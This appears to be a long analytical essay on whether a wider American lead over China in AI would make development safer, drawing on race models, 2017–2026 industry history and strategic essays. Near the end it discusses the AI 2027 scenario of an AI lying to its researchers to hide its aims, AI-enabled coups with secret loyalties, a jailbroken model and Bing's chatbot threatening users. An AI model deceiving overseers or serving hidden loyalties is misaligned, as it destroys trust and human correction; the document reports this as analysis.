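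The leader can expect to win without such a gamble, but it may still hurry, because winning quickly ends the race before the follower can cause a disaster. Stafford and colleagues therefore find that a gap is more dangerous than a tie when enmity is high and the follower's basic technology has a fair chance of working. When enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, the tie is more dangerous, as in the original model. When enmity is low enough and the follower is weak enough, neither state deploys anything until it is safe.

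The proof requires, among other conditions, that the cautious option carry little risk and that progress be either slow enough or fast enough. The results also use the safest equilibrium whenever there are several, so they describe the best case for how rivals behave. Because the model has only three levels of knowledge, we cannot use it to determine whether a China seven months behind counts as nearly level or as a frustrated follower.

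Still, the pattern resembles the Soviet gamble in Cuba in 1962. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency among players of a laboratory game. If the pattern holds for AI, lengthening a short American lead could increase the danger before a longer lead reduced it.

Stafford and colleagues are wary of other countries helping the follower catch up or helping the leader pull away. They think reducing enmity may work better. In their model, that never raises the risk of disaster, whereas safety research sometimes does. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states avoid their most powerful technology when deploying it carries a 25% risk of disaster. If research cut that risk to 16%, both would deploy it at every stage of the race, and a disaster would become more likely overall.

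### What makes a close rival dangerous

The danger of a close rival depends first on how much the winner takes. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add to the race model a promise by every company to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. This makes losing less bad, which has the same effect as lower enmity. If the companies pledge half the prize and consider its going to those causes only 20% as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 0.8 falls to 0.44. With a lead of 0.2, the risk of disaster then drops from 75% to 55%.

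Governments would find this harder. They can share money, but a decisive military advantage is difficult to divide, and a winner that had one could break its promise. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a bargain in which the leader shares other discoveries if the follower stays out of one dangerous technology. According to a later paper that Trager co-wrote, the bargain works only if the two are not too close. A follower that is nearly level has more reason to think it can win outright.

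The models also assume that developers give up some speed to be safe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, vary how much they give up. If customers will buy only safe products, as with self-driving cars, a company may lose little by being careful. Close rivals then both stay safe, and widening the gap between them can push the weaker one to cut corners. If companies lose a lot by being careful, helping the stronger competitor is usually better than helping the weaker one.

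Jensen and colleagues also calculate what happens when one competitor gets cheaper compute. With a large enough subsidy, that competitor can win easily at almost any level of safety, so the risk falls towards zero, but a small subsidy can raise the risk. They tested these claims for many combinations of parameter values and did not prove them in general. Export controls work differently, by restricting the follower, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a slightly longer American lead would bring the benefits of an enormous one.

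The safe monopolist depends on a further assumption, which Jensen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The leader wants to win but, once victory is secure, gains nothing from building a more powerful system or having one sooner. A real company would earn money from both, and a government might want military uses. McNamara's Pentagon kept adding missiles even when it had a large lead. If the leader benefits from speed in ways other than winning, removing the rival removes only one of its reasons to hurry.

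In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team also chooses its safety level once, and can adjust it by arbitrarily small amounts. The ability to make such small adjustments is much of the reason a tie is so bad. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets each state choose only between pausing and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Suppose two equal states would each win half the time if both paused, a lone racer always wins, and the loser gets nothing. Breaking the pause then raises a state's chance of a safe victory from 50% to 85%, but brings a 15% risk of catastrophe. That is worthwhile only if a catastrophe is less than about 2.3 times as bad as victory is good.

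If both states think a catastrophe would be worse than that, neither wants to break the pause first. But each would still race if it expected the other to, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. Roussel and colleagues also find that if the states are near parity and fear catastrophe too little, racing remains the only stable outcome.

Rivals do not reliably become more careful when they can make repeated decisions. The follower's gamble also appears in a model where states choose again in every period. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two firms change speed at any moment and finds that, at intermediate levels of danger, either racing or holding back can be stable.

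Finally, models of two states treat each country as one developer with one level of safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. In their model, dividing the same total resources among more firms leads them to spend more on speed and less on safety. With enough firms, they keep racing even though each would expect reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would still hit a firm that had dropped out, so it may as well try to win.

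A country with several leading companies may therefore take much less care than its lead over the next country would allow.

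## American firms racing one another, from 2017 to today

The United States has had several leading AI companies for years, and for most of that time China was clearly behind. In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, say that two Chinese models released in 2024, Zhipu's GLM-4 and DeepSeek's V3, matched Western frontier performance. The years from 2017 to 2023 are therefore the nearest thing we have to a natural experiment on whether a wide national lead makes developers careful. Some developers were careful in those years, but their caution seems to have depended on how far ahead they were of other American companies.

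### A plan in Beijing

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American fears of losing an AI race date from that year, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation of how technology companies have used the Chinese threat. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as important as the space race. Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of public dollars to match it, but one official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

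The Pentagon's yearly request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. But private investors paid for most of the progress in frontier AI, and they did so for commercial reasons. Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

### "As large of a lead as possible"

The government did more to slow China than to speed up American laboratories. In 2019 and 2020 the first Trump administration cut the Chinese telecoms company Huawei off from American technology, including chips made abroad with American tools. Joe Biden's advisers had a newer worry, that AI might become so capable that it would leave rival armies and economies far behind, according to WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, which draws on interviews with more than ten former officials and policy experts.

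Several of these advisers had worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. In 2020 one of them, Saif Khan, argued there for restricting exports of chip-making equipment, so that China would keep relying on democracies for the best chips. Another, Ben Buchanan, warned that the United States was running out of time to limit China's access to compute. Once in the White House, they and their colleagues began by trying to restrict the equipment. By 2021 some of them thought this was too little, because Chinese developers could still buy the best chips from American companies. They set out to block those sales as well.

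Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, announced a change of doctrine in September 2022. The United States had tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" in key technologies, but for advanced chips, he said, it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later, on 7 October, the government published rules that stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips in China, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains. The rules also restricted the tools for making such chips. Sheehan (2022), in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, judged that they would largely deprive China of the computing power to train AI at scale.

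Officials gave WIRED different reasons for the export controls. Some were thinking of artificial general intelligence, and some believed a powerful system might build better ones, so that an early lead would compound. Some worried about automated hacking or biological weapons. Others said their concern had little to do with AI and pointed to reports that a Chinese company had used American software to design chips for a supercomputer that helped develop hypersonic missiles. Not everyone in the administration expected the controls to work. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, later called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand" and described them as speed bumps.

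According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. No Chinese model was yet close to the American ones. So in this natural experiment, the American government had a comfortable lead and tried to lengthen it, much as McNamara's Pentagon did with missiles. This wasn't racing in the strict sense, because the controls slowed China without speeding up any American laboratory. But Sullivan's plan for the lead was to invest, recruit talent, protect technology and work with allies, and he did not propose using any of the lead to give safety work more time.

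A year later Biden did sign an executive order that made developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results to the government. This is probably the best example of federal caution from the period, but the order did not require companies to wait for good results before releasing a model.

### Who the companies were afraid of

Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but kept it from the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it spread very fast. In December, Google's executives told staff that the company had more reputation to lose than a start-up and had to move more conservatively. The New York Times reported before the end of the year that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft announced one for its search engine, Bing, the next day. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief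 executive, told The Verge that he wanted people to know his company had made Google dance. Within days, Bing's chatbot was threatening some of its users, and Microsoft limited how long anyone could talk to it.

OpenAI had also been in a hurry. According to The New York Times, some of its executives feared that a rival would release a chatbot first. The Atlantic later reported that, according to rumours inside OpenAI, the rival was Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees.

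Anthropic trained the first version of its model, Claude, in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. That same month OpenAI released GPT-4, after six months of work to make it safer. OpenAI said it took that long partly because of the danger of a race that lowers safety standards. But Microsoft had already been running an early version of GPT-4 in Bing for five weeks.

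These delays are the best evidence from the natural experiment that a lead can give developers more time. While China was far behind, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a system they could have released sooner. But Google and Anthropic stopped waiting when another American company caught up with or passed them, even though the American lead over China had hardly changed. The caution depended on a company's lead over its nearest competitor.

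OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests into one week, and The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives wanted to get ahead of Google.

After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, Altman wrote that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", meaning bring them forward. This is direct evidence that a closer Chinese rival can make an American laboratory move faster, though he did not say by how much.

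After that, the effects of American and Chinese competition are harder to separate. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, down from months. By then DeepSeek, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI were all close competitors. OpenAI also revised its safety policy that month so that it could relax some requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause applies whether the other developer is American or Chinese. In December 2025 Altman declared his own "code red" in response to competition from Google, which had just released Gemini 3.

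Executives mostly named American competitors, with DeepSeek as the main exception. This evidence is biased, because companies tend to name the rivals their customers might switch to. Fear of China could still have a less visible effect, by making investors more generous or officials more lenient.

### The test in 2026

According to Brookings, the four American companies planned to spend an average of about $160 billion each in 2026, compared with about $18 billion a year for Alibaba. Staying ahead of China doesn't seem to require each of them to spend so much more than any Chinese competitor. Each has much more reason to do so if another American company is doing the same. Some of the spending isn't part of a race, because these companies also rent computing power to customers and would build data centres to meet demand even without rivals.

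In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk agreed. David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, replied that Amodei and the other leaders were setting the pace themselves. He told them that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

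Sacks's reply implies that the speed of the race comes from the companies, which people who call the race domestic also believe. Even so, a company may not be able to stop easily on its own. Dropping out would not protect it from a catastrophe that another company caused, so the leading companies would have to slow down together.

The historian Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. The natural experiment of 2022 to 2024 shows that the race between companies can run without much pressure from the other. Competition among American companies was enough to make them cut short their own precautions and move faster, while no Chinese company was close enough to take their customers.

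But the experiment has three weaknesses. First, few people thought a 2023 chatbot could cause a catastrophe, so companies were risking embarrassment more than disaster. A company that found something really dangerous in its newest system might make more use of a national lead. Second, American leaders may have hurried because they expected China to catch up later, in which case China affected them even when it was far behind. Third, we have no United States without a Chinese rival to compare with. We therefore can't tell from these years whether China shortened the American timeline by a month or by a year.

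### Selling the Chinese threat

Companies have long found the Chinese threat useful in Washington. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make the country fall behind Chinese competitors. His prepared notes for the hearing, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), also included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Facebook was then in trouble over its handling of users' personal data, an issue that had little to do with China.

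In its 2025 advice on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and, according to Transformer, in every policy proposal. It cited China as a reason to build data centres faster, increase the government's use of AI, and loosen copyright limits on training data. OpenAI also objected to state AI laws on grounds of competitiveness and national security, and Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic urged the government to remove regulatory barriers to rapid deployment, though it also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess powerful models quickly.

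Some of the people making the argument gained from it directly. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In 2022 his company won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million. The day after Trump's second inauguration, Wang bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling Trump that America had to win "the AI War".

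Companies have also cited the threat from China to ask for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that China cannot build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which makes the chips, called the controls misguided and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both may sincerely want to beat China and disagree about how, but each asks for the policy that suits its own business or outlook, so fear of China alone cannot explain their positions.

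Ó hÉigeartaigh set out the fullest version of this criticism in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) makes the similar case that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the existing race to AGI is mostly between companies headquartered in the United States. The sources for this view overlap a good deal and should count as one line of research published by several outlets. Transformer bases much of its investigation on a forthcoming paper that its reporter wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also co-wrote the article in The Wire China.

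The best-supported finding in this research is that companies gain from the story and spend money to spread it. That doesn't make the story false. Rendall and colleagues think some of its promoters probably believe it, while others may be inflating the threat. They add that if the story takes hold, China might feel compelled to race even if it is not racing now.

Those who take the threat seriously can cite China's own plans rather than American lobbyists' claims. The 2017 plan set a date for leading the world in AI. In October 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, to occupy the high ground in critical AI technologies, and in April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology and pressed for mastery of high-end chips. Abiri, who teaches law in China and criticises the race argument in both countries, finds that the argument has influenced Chinese rules too. A draft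 regulation on generative AI would have required a licence before release. The final version of July 2023 dropped the blanket licensing requirement but kept security assessments and strict controls on content. If Abiri is right that the race argument led to this change, China, which was behind, also gave up a safeguard to catch up.

The two camps are partly arguing about different things. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that the countries will compete, but deny that Beijing is racing to build AGI, and point out that China has no Manhattan Project for it. An American official who worried about hypersonic missiles had a reason to restrict chips whether or not Chinese leaders believed in AGI, but no comparable reason to want American laboratories to test their models less.

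### China as a reason to reject safety rules

China is the reason the United States lacks a safety rule only if someone with a vote opposed the rule and would have supported it if not for China. Politicians often cite China, but few cases clearly meet this standard.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill but gave a different reason, that it singled out the largest models without considering whether they were used in risky settings. The lobbying may have influenced him, but his veto message is not evidence that it did.

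Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and the day DeepSeek released R1. Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. But the Republican platform had promised the repeal six months earlier, so R1 cannot have caused it. Sacks was citing a close Chinese rival to justify a decision that Trump had already made.

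A few months later, the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that the United States would lose the race to China without it. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In Texas, Representative Brian Harrison warned that "hyper regulatory" approaches could cost the country its edge over China, according to Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards*. The state adopted its AI law anyway. The argument is common in both parties, but lawmakers sometimes vote against it.

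The cases from 2026 are stronger. On 13 September a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He answered that the United States was leading China and that he wanted "to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI needed some guardrails but the country must not lose its edge over China. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) expects no significant safety law before a major incident.

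Two weeks later Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz of Texas blocked it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). When Cruz announced a hearing in 2025, he said the way to beat China was to outrace it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". He has also said, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, that losing the race would be devastating for global values. Competition with China was therefore probably a motive for his objection to Warner's bill, but he might well have objected without it because he dislikes European-style regulation.

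Trump also had more than one reason. In the same remarks, he blamed "negative forces" for the warnings about AI and said the warnings were about things that would not happen. Someone who believes that could reject a safety rule even without a Chinese rival. Competition with China more plausibly influences Johnson's position, because he says he wants safety measures but cites China as the limit on them.

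A longer lead might not weaken this argument. Zuckerberg used it in 2018 and Andreessen Horowitz used it against SB 1047, both before DeepSeek's R1 made China look close to most people in Washington. Trump gave the lead itself as the reason not to slow down, and a president who wants to protect a lead could say the same if China were two years behind.

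## The argument over American dominance, 2024–2026

When Trump said in September 2026 that he wanted to keep America's lead over China, he was giving a reason not to slow down. The best-known arguments for a long lead had promised the reverse, that a country far enough ahead could afford to slow down when its systems became dangerous. Their case needs four claims to be true:

- The leader can spend part of its lead on safety and still be ahead.
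- The leader will choose to spend it that way.
- A close rival takes this option away.
- A democracy would use dominance better than the Chinese government would.

A leader can pause to fix problems and still be ahead if its lead is longer than the pause and it knows what to fix. That claim is mostly arithmetic, but the others are about how governments and companies behave, and the evidence for them is much patchier.

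### Cashing in a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems more capable than people until the company fired him in April 2024. That June he published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he predicted that superintelligence would do the work of billions of scientists and engineers and achieve a century of military progress in less than a decade.

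Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it beat the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner argues that with superintelligence, tiny drones might find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons, and better sensors might track its submarines. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war is no evidence that a technological lead can overcome them. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against a superintelligence.

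Aschenbrenner also argues that a large lead would leave room for safety. He expects a period in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. During that period, the leader might have to delay for six months, or move much of its compute from making systems stronger to making them controllable. A leader two years ahead could give up some of its lead to do this, but he writes that a leader only two months ahead would have no margin for safety.

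The safety and military benefits of a lead are hard to separate. Aschenbrenner writes that a couple of years' lead would mean "complete dominance", so the lead he wants for safety is long enough to strip China of its nuclear deterrent. American officials might intend to use the lead only for a safety pause, but Chinese officials would also have to plan for losing their deterrent.

A lead over China also makes a pause possible only if someone can impose it on every American laboratory. Aschenbrenner wanted the government to take over the leading laboratories, which would have ended the competition that led Google and Anthropic to cut short their earlier delays. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, compared the essay's forecasts with later events and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Commercial deals and looser export controls do not fit the security effort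 that Aschenbrenner expected. Rendall and colleagues add that he assumed Washington would treat safety as an important goal. The Trump administration has instead announced that it wants "global AI dominance", and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend. The claim that the leader will use its lead for safety therefore rests on an assumption about the government, which so far hasn't behaved as the argument requires.

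Aschenbrenner thinks it fanciful to expect a safety treaty before one side has won. He argues that cheating on an arms treaty in the 1980s would have gained a country little, because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, but a country that secretly broke an AI agreement could pull ahead for good within months. He would have the United States wait until its victory was clear, then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of AI in return for rules on safety and proliferation.

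He says America took this path with nuclear weapons, but the history only partly supports this. The United States offered a deal while it had the only atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union blocked it. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came in 1968, after five countries had tested them, and Washington negotiated it with Moscow.

Aschenbrenner has since gained a financial stake in AI. He founded an AI-focused investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University.

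### From a coalition to a unipolar world

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar proposal in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes the other half of his plan, to share the benefits of AI with "a wider and wider group of countries" in exchange for their support. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

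Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against racing to AGI, replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy would harm American security, whatever one's views on ethics or geopolitics. His main reason is that nobody knows how to control AGI, so building it first would not in itself mean winning.

Amodei returned to the subject in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1. He expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he thought building it would take millions of chips, which several American companies would certainly have. If China had them too, the world would be bipolar, and China might then take a commanding lead by putting more talent and money into military uses and drawing on its large industrial base. If China did not, the world would be unipolar, with the United States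 and its allies alone at the frontier, at least for a time. They might make that lead last, because AI can help build better AI.

Amodei's essay defends chip controls on the grounds that smuggling has limits. He argued that a billion dollars' worth of trade can stay hidden, but ten billion or a hundred billion is hard to hide. He also said the aim was to stop authoritarian countries from dominating militarily, and that everybody should share in the medical and scientific benefits of AI.

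Amodei prefers an American lead because he expects rough parity to end in Chinese dominance. His essay doesn't discuss using a lead to make AI safe. China's industrial strength is a reason to take that prediction seriously, but he offers no evidence that a balance between two countries with powerful AI would tip toward China. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* reluctantly favors an American AI dystopia over a Chinese one, but denies that these are the only choices.

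Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, went further and told CNN that it "does not matter" which country gets there first, according to *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that attacks him for saying so. Neither Huang nor Amodei is a disinterested judge of how much a lead is worth.

### A lead of 12 to 24 months

In May 2026, Anthropic based a policy programme on this contrast. Its paper *2028* describes two possible futures. In the good one, American models lead Chinese ones by 12 to 24 months, and the gap is growing. When American companies make a large advance in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the bad one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, the Chinese government uses them for hacking and for repression on a huge scale, and cheap Chinese data centres serve much of the developing world.

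To reach the good future, Anthropic wants the government to close the loopholes through which Chinese developers get American chips, stop those developers from distilling American models, and help American companies sell AI abroad. These measures would protect Anthropic's own products and customers whether or not they improved national security.

The gap in the bad scenario is close to today's. Anthropic puts American models "at least several months" ahead, and Epoch AI's average was seven months. Anthropic is therefore asking for a lead roughly two or three times as long as today's, though it presents its plan as defending an existing advantage.

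Unlike Amodei's essay on DeepSeek, the 2028 paper connects the gap to safety. Anthropic argues that with Chinese laboratories close behind, companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release models without prudent tests, and governments might become reluctant to regulate. It cites a finding that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025. It also cites a test in which an American government centre used a common trick to get round the safeguards on one DeepSeek model, which then complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

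These figures are a good reason to worry about a careless laboratory reaching the frontier first. They do not show whether a close race makes anyone less careful, because DeepSeek might have skipped the same precautions if it had been two years behind. OpenAI's reaction to R1 is better evidence of that effect, though it is a single case, and Altman did not say that OpenAI cut any tests.

In the good future Anthropic describes, the democracies use their "breathing room" to set rules for AI and to spread its use, and nobody uses the lead to pause development. The lead grows in this scenario, whereas it would probably shrink if the leader slowed down. Four months after Anthropic described this future, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, which is some sign that he also wants a lead for the sake of safety.

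The paper's account of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software flaws on its own, is better evidence that a lead can be useful for safety. In April 2026 Anthropic released the model only to selected partners. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security flaws in a month than in all of 2025. A restricted release like this protects people only until somebody else offers a similar model, so even a few months' lead was useful here. But delaying a release, as Anthropic did, probably harms a company less than delaying the development of its next model.

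Anthropic also objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won. If there is no such line, the United States would have to keep rebuilding a lead of 12 to 24 months, since each new generation of models might need its own pause, which would use up some of that lead.

### When the leader finds its AI lying

*AI 2027*, a forecast published in 2025 by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field. OpenBrain's researchers discover that their AI has been lying to them about research into how it works, and they suspect that the finished research would expose the AI's real aims. Midway through the story, the news leaks and causes an outcry, and OpenBrain must choose between continuing at full speed and slowing down by going back to a weaker model. The evidence is frightening but speculative,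 and China is only a few months behind.

If China were two years behind, OpenBrain could go back to the weaker model on a suspicion, because a mistake would set it back only a few months. The same delay could lose it the lead if China were only a few months behind. Its managers would then want something close to proof before switching back, and since early signs of deception rarely amount to proof, they would be more likely to keep using the stronger model.

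The company managers and senior defence officials making the decision also have a reason to continue that has nothing to do with China. They would lose a good deal of power by slowing down, and a longer American lead would not change that.

In the original story, no other American company is close to OpenBrain. By early 2026 several companies were competing for first place, so the group wrote a variation, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which two American rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain. A company with domestic rivals that close would gain little freedom from a longer lead over China. The stories are not evidence of what real managers would do, since their writers chose the circumstances. By July 2026 the group was proposing to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

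### A reason to attack

A country that wants a lead long enough for safety also has to get through the period when its rival can see the lead growing. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival might attack first, and they base this argument on beliefs that advocates of racing already hold.

They extend the argument to loss of control. An AI system would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it arrived suddenly, because with gradual progress other countries would keep up or intervene early. But sudden progress leaves the least time to learn how to control the system, and a system able to overpower every army is the most dangerous kind to lose control of. Anyone who wants to race because the advantage would be decisive should therefore also expect a high risk of losing control.

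The United States would lose its lead if China could steal American models, but making American laboratories secure enough to prevent theft, as Aschenbrenner demands, would give China more reason to attack them. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly went to war with the leader. The players had to take the power of the technology as given, so the game is evidence of what people do once they believe in a decisive advantage, and real governments may never believe AI offers one.

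Katzke and Futerman think an attack is less likely in a close race, but a close race would eliminate the safety margin that advocates give as a reason for going fast. If Katzke and Futerman are right about both dangers, a longer lead gives more time for safety but also gives the rival more reason to attack.

Aschenbrenner himself expects strong incentives to disable an enemy's computing clusters before that enemy gains a permanent lead, and he wants to offer China a deal partly to prevent a desperate attack. But he would offer it when an American victory became clear, which is also when an attack would be most tempting. China would then have to rely on a promise of noninterference that the United States could break at little risk.

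Katzke and Futerman would rather have both countries agree not to build superintelligence. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their printed table gives 0 to a country that races alone and 2 to the other, but these two payoffs must be swapped to fit their description. With that correction, a country does better by holding back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

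That is a low bar, but another of their examples sets a much higher one. Suppose the United States is 90% confident that it can control superintelligence, sees a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't, and regards losing control and Chinese dominance as equally bad. It would build the system, because a 10% risk of disaster is better than a 20% risk. With the same confidence in its control, it would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would hold back too.

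The required trust differs so much because even a lone victory is nearly worthless in the table, while victory with a controlled system counts as perfectly safe in the example. Both sets of numbers are invented. The case for mutual restraint therefore depends heavily on how bad each government thinks winning would be.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a country seeking dominance through a monopoly on superintelligence should expect to provoke its rivals into sabotage. They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety and Schmidt used to run Google. Wang had bought his newspaper advertisement about winning "the AI War" six weeks before the paper appeared.

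The sabotage could escalate in steps. A rival would first spy on the project to find out how threatening it was. It might then use insiders or hackers to spoil training runs without revealing itself. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling systems or power supply with cyberweapons, then bomb the data centre. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang advise the United States against seeking a monopoly on AI, but they still want it to compete and to keep dangerous systems away from rogue groups.

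If they are right, China could restrain the United States with spies, hackers and missiles even if its AI models were two years behind.

But it would also need to notice a bid for dominance in time. The decisive step might be a better training method or a system that has started to improve itself, and neither can be seen from a satellite. If a government made an error about AI as large as the one behind the missile gap, it might strike a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one.

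The trigger for an attack is also hard to define, because AI takes over AI research gradually, whereas a missile launch is a single event. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that AI was already speeding up the development of new models. A government that had threatened to attack once AI started to improve AI would by now have had to attack or abandon the threat. If a government waited for superintelligence, the leading country might already be able to defend its data centres.

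A government could also misread a crisis. Rendall and colleagues worry that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems. Large training runs can fail for ordinary reasons, so it also seems possible that a laboratory would mistake a bug for sabotage and persuade its government to retaliate.

Even successful sabotage might not achieve much. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, delayed uranium enrichment but did not end it. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise expect deterrence to slow AI progress but not stop it permanently. They also warn that if AI projects become very hard to hack, the threat would depend on missiles alone, and any attempt to carry it out would be an act of open war. The two later wrote the paper on the triple risk with Rendall, so their doubts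 and his are not independent.

They do see one advantage of deterrence over racing, which is that countries that deter each other's most dangerous projects slow each other down instead of speeding each other up. But this would improve safety only if somebody used the extra time for safety work, and a government that feared sabotage might use it to hide and fortify its data centres.

### Who would hold the power

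Those who believe a democracy would use dominance better start from China's record. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where the authorities combine facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring to control ethnic minorities. Rulers have always needed people to carry out repression, and AI may remove that need. Aschenbrenner thinks a dictator whose police and soldiers were obedient machines would no longer have to fear coups or uprisings, so the dictatorship might never end.

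Katzke and Futerman agree that a world led by the United States would be better than one led by China or Russia if the United States remained a democracy, but they doubt that it would. An AI system that cannot disobey is as useful to an American president, general or chief executive as to a Chinese official. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, but an AI system could do so only if it had principles that overrule its operators. A country building AI quickly and secretly would have little chance to work out those principles.

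Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). The paper describes leaders who replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to themselves, and developers who build secret loyalties into systems that other people rely on. A small group might also keep the most capable systems for itself. That last danger depends on the group's lead over everyone else in its own country, so it could exist whether China was two months or two years behind.

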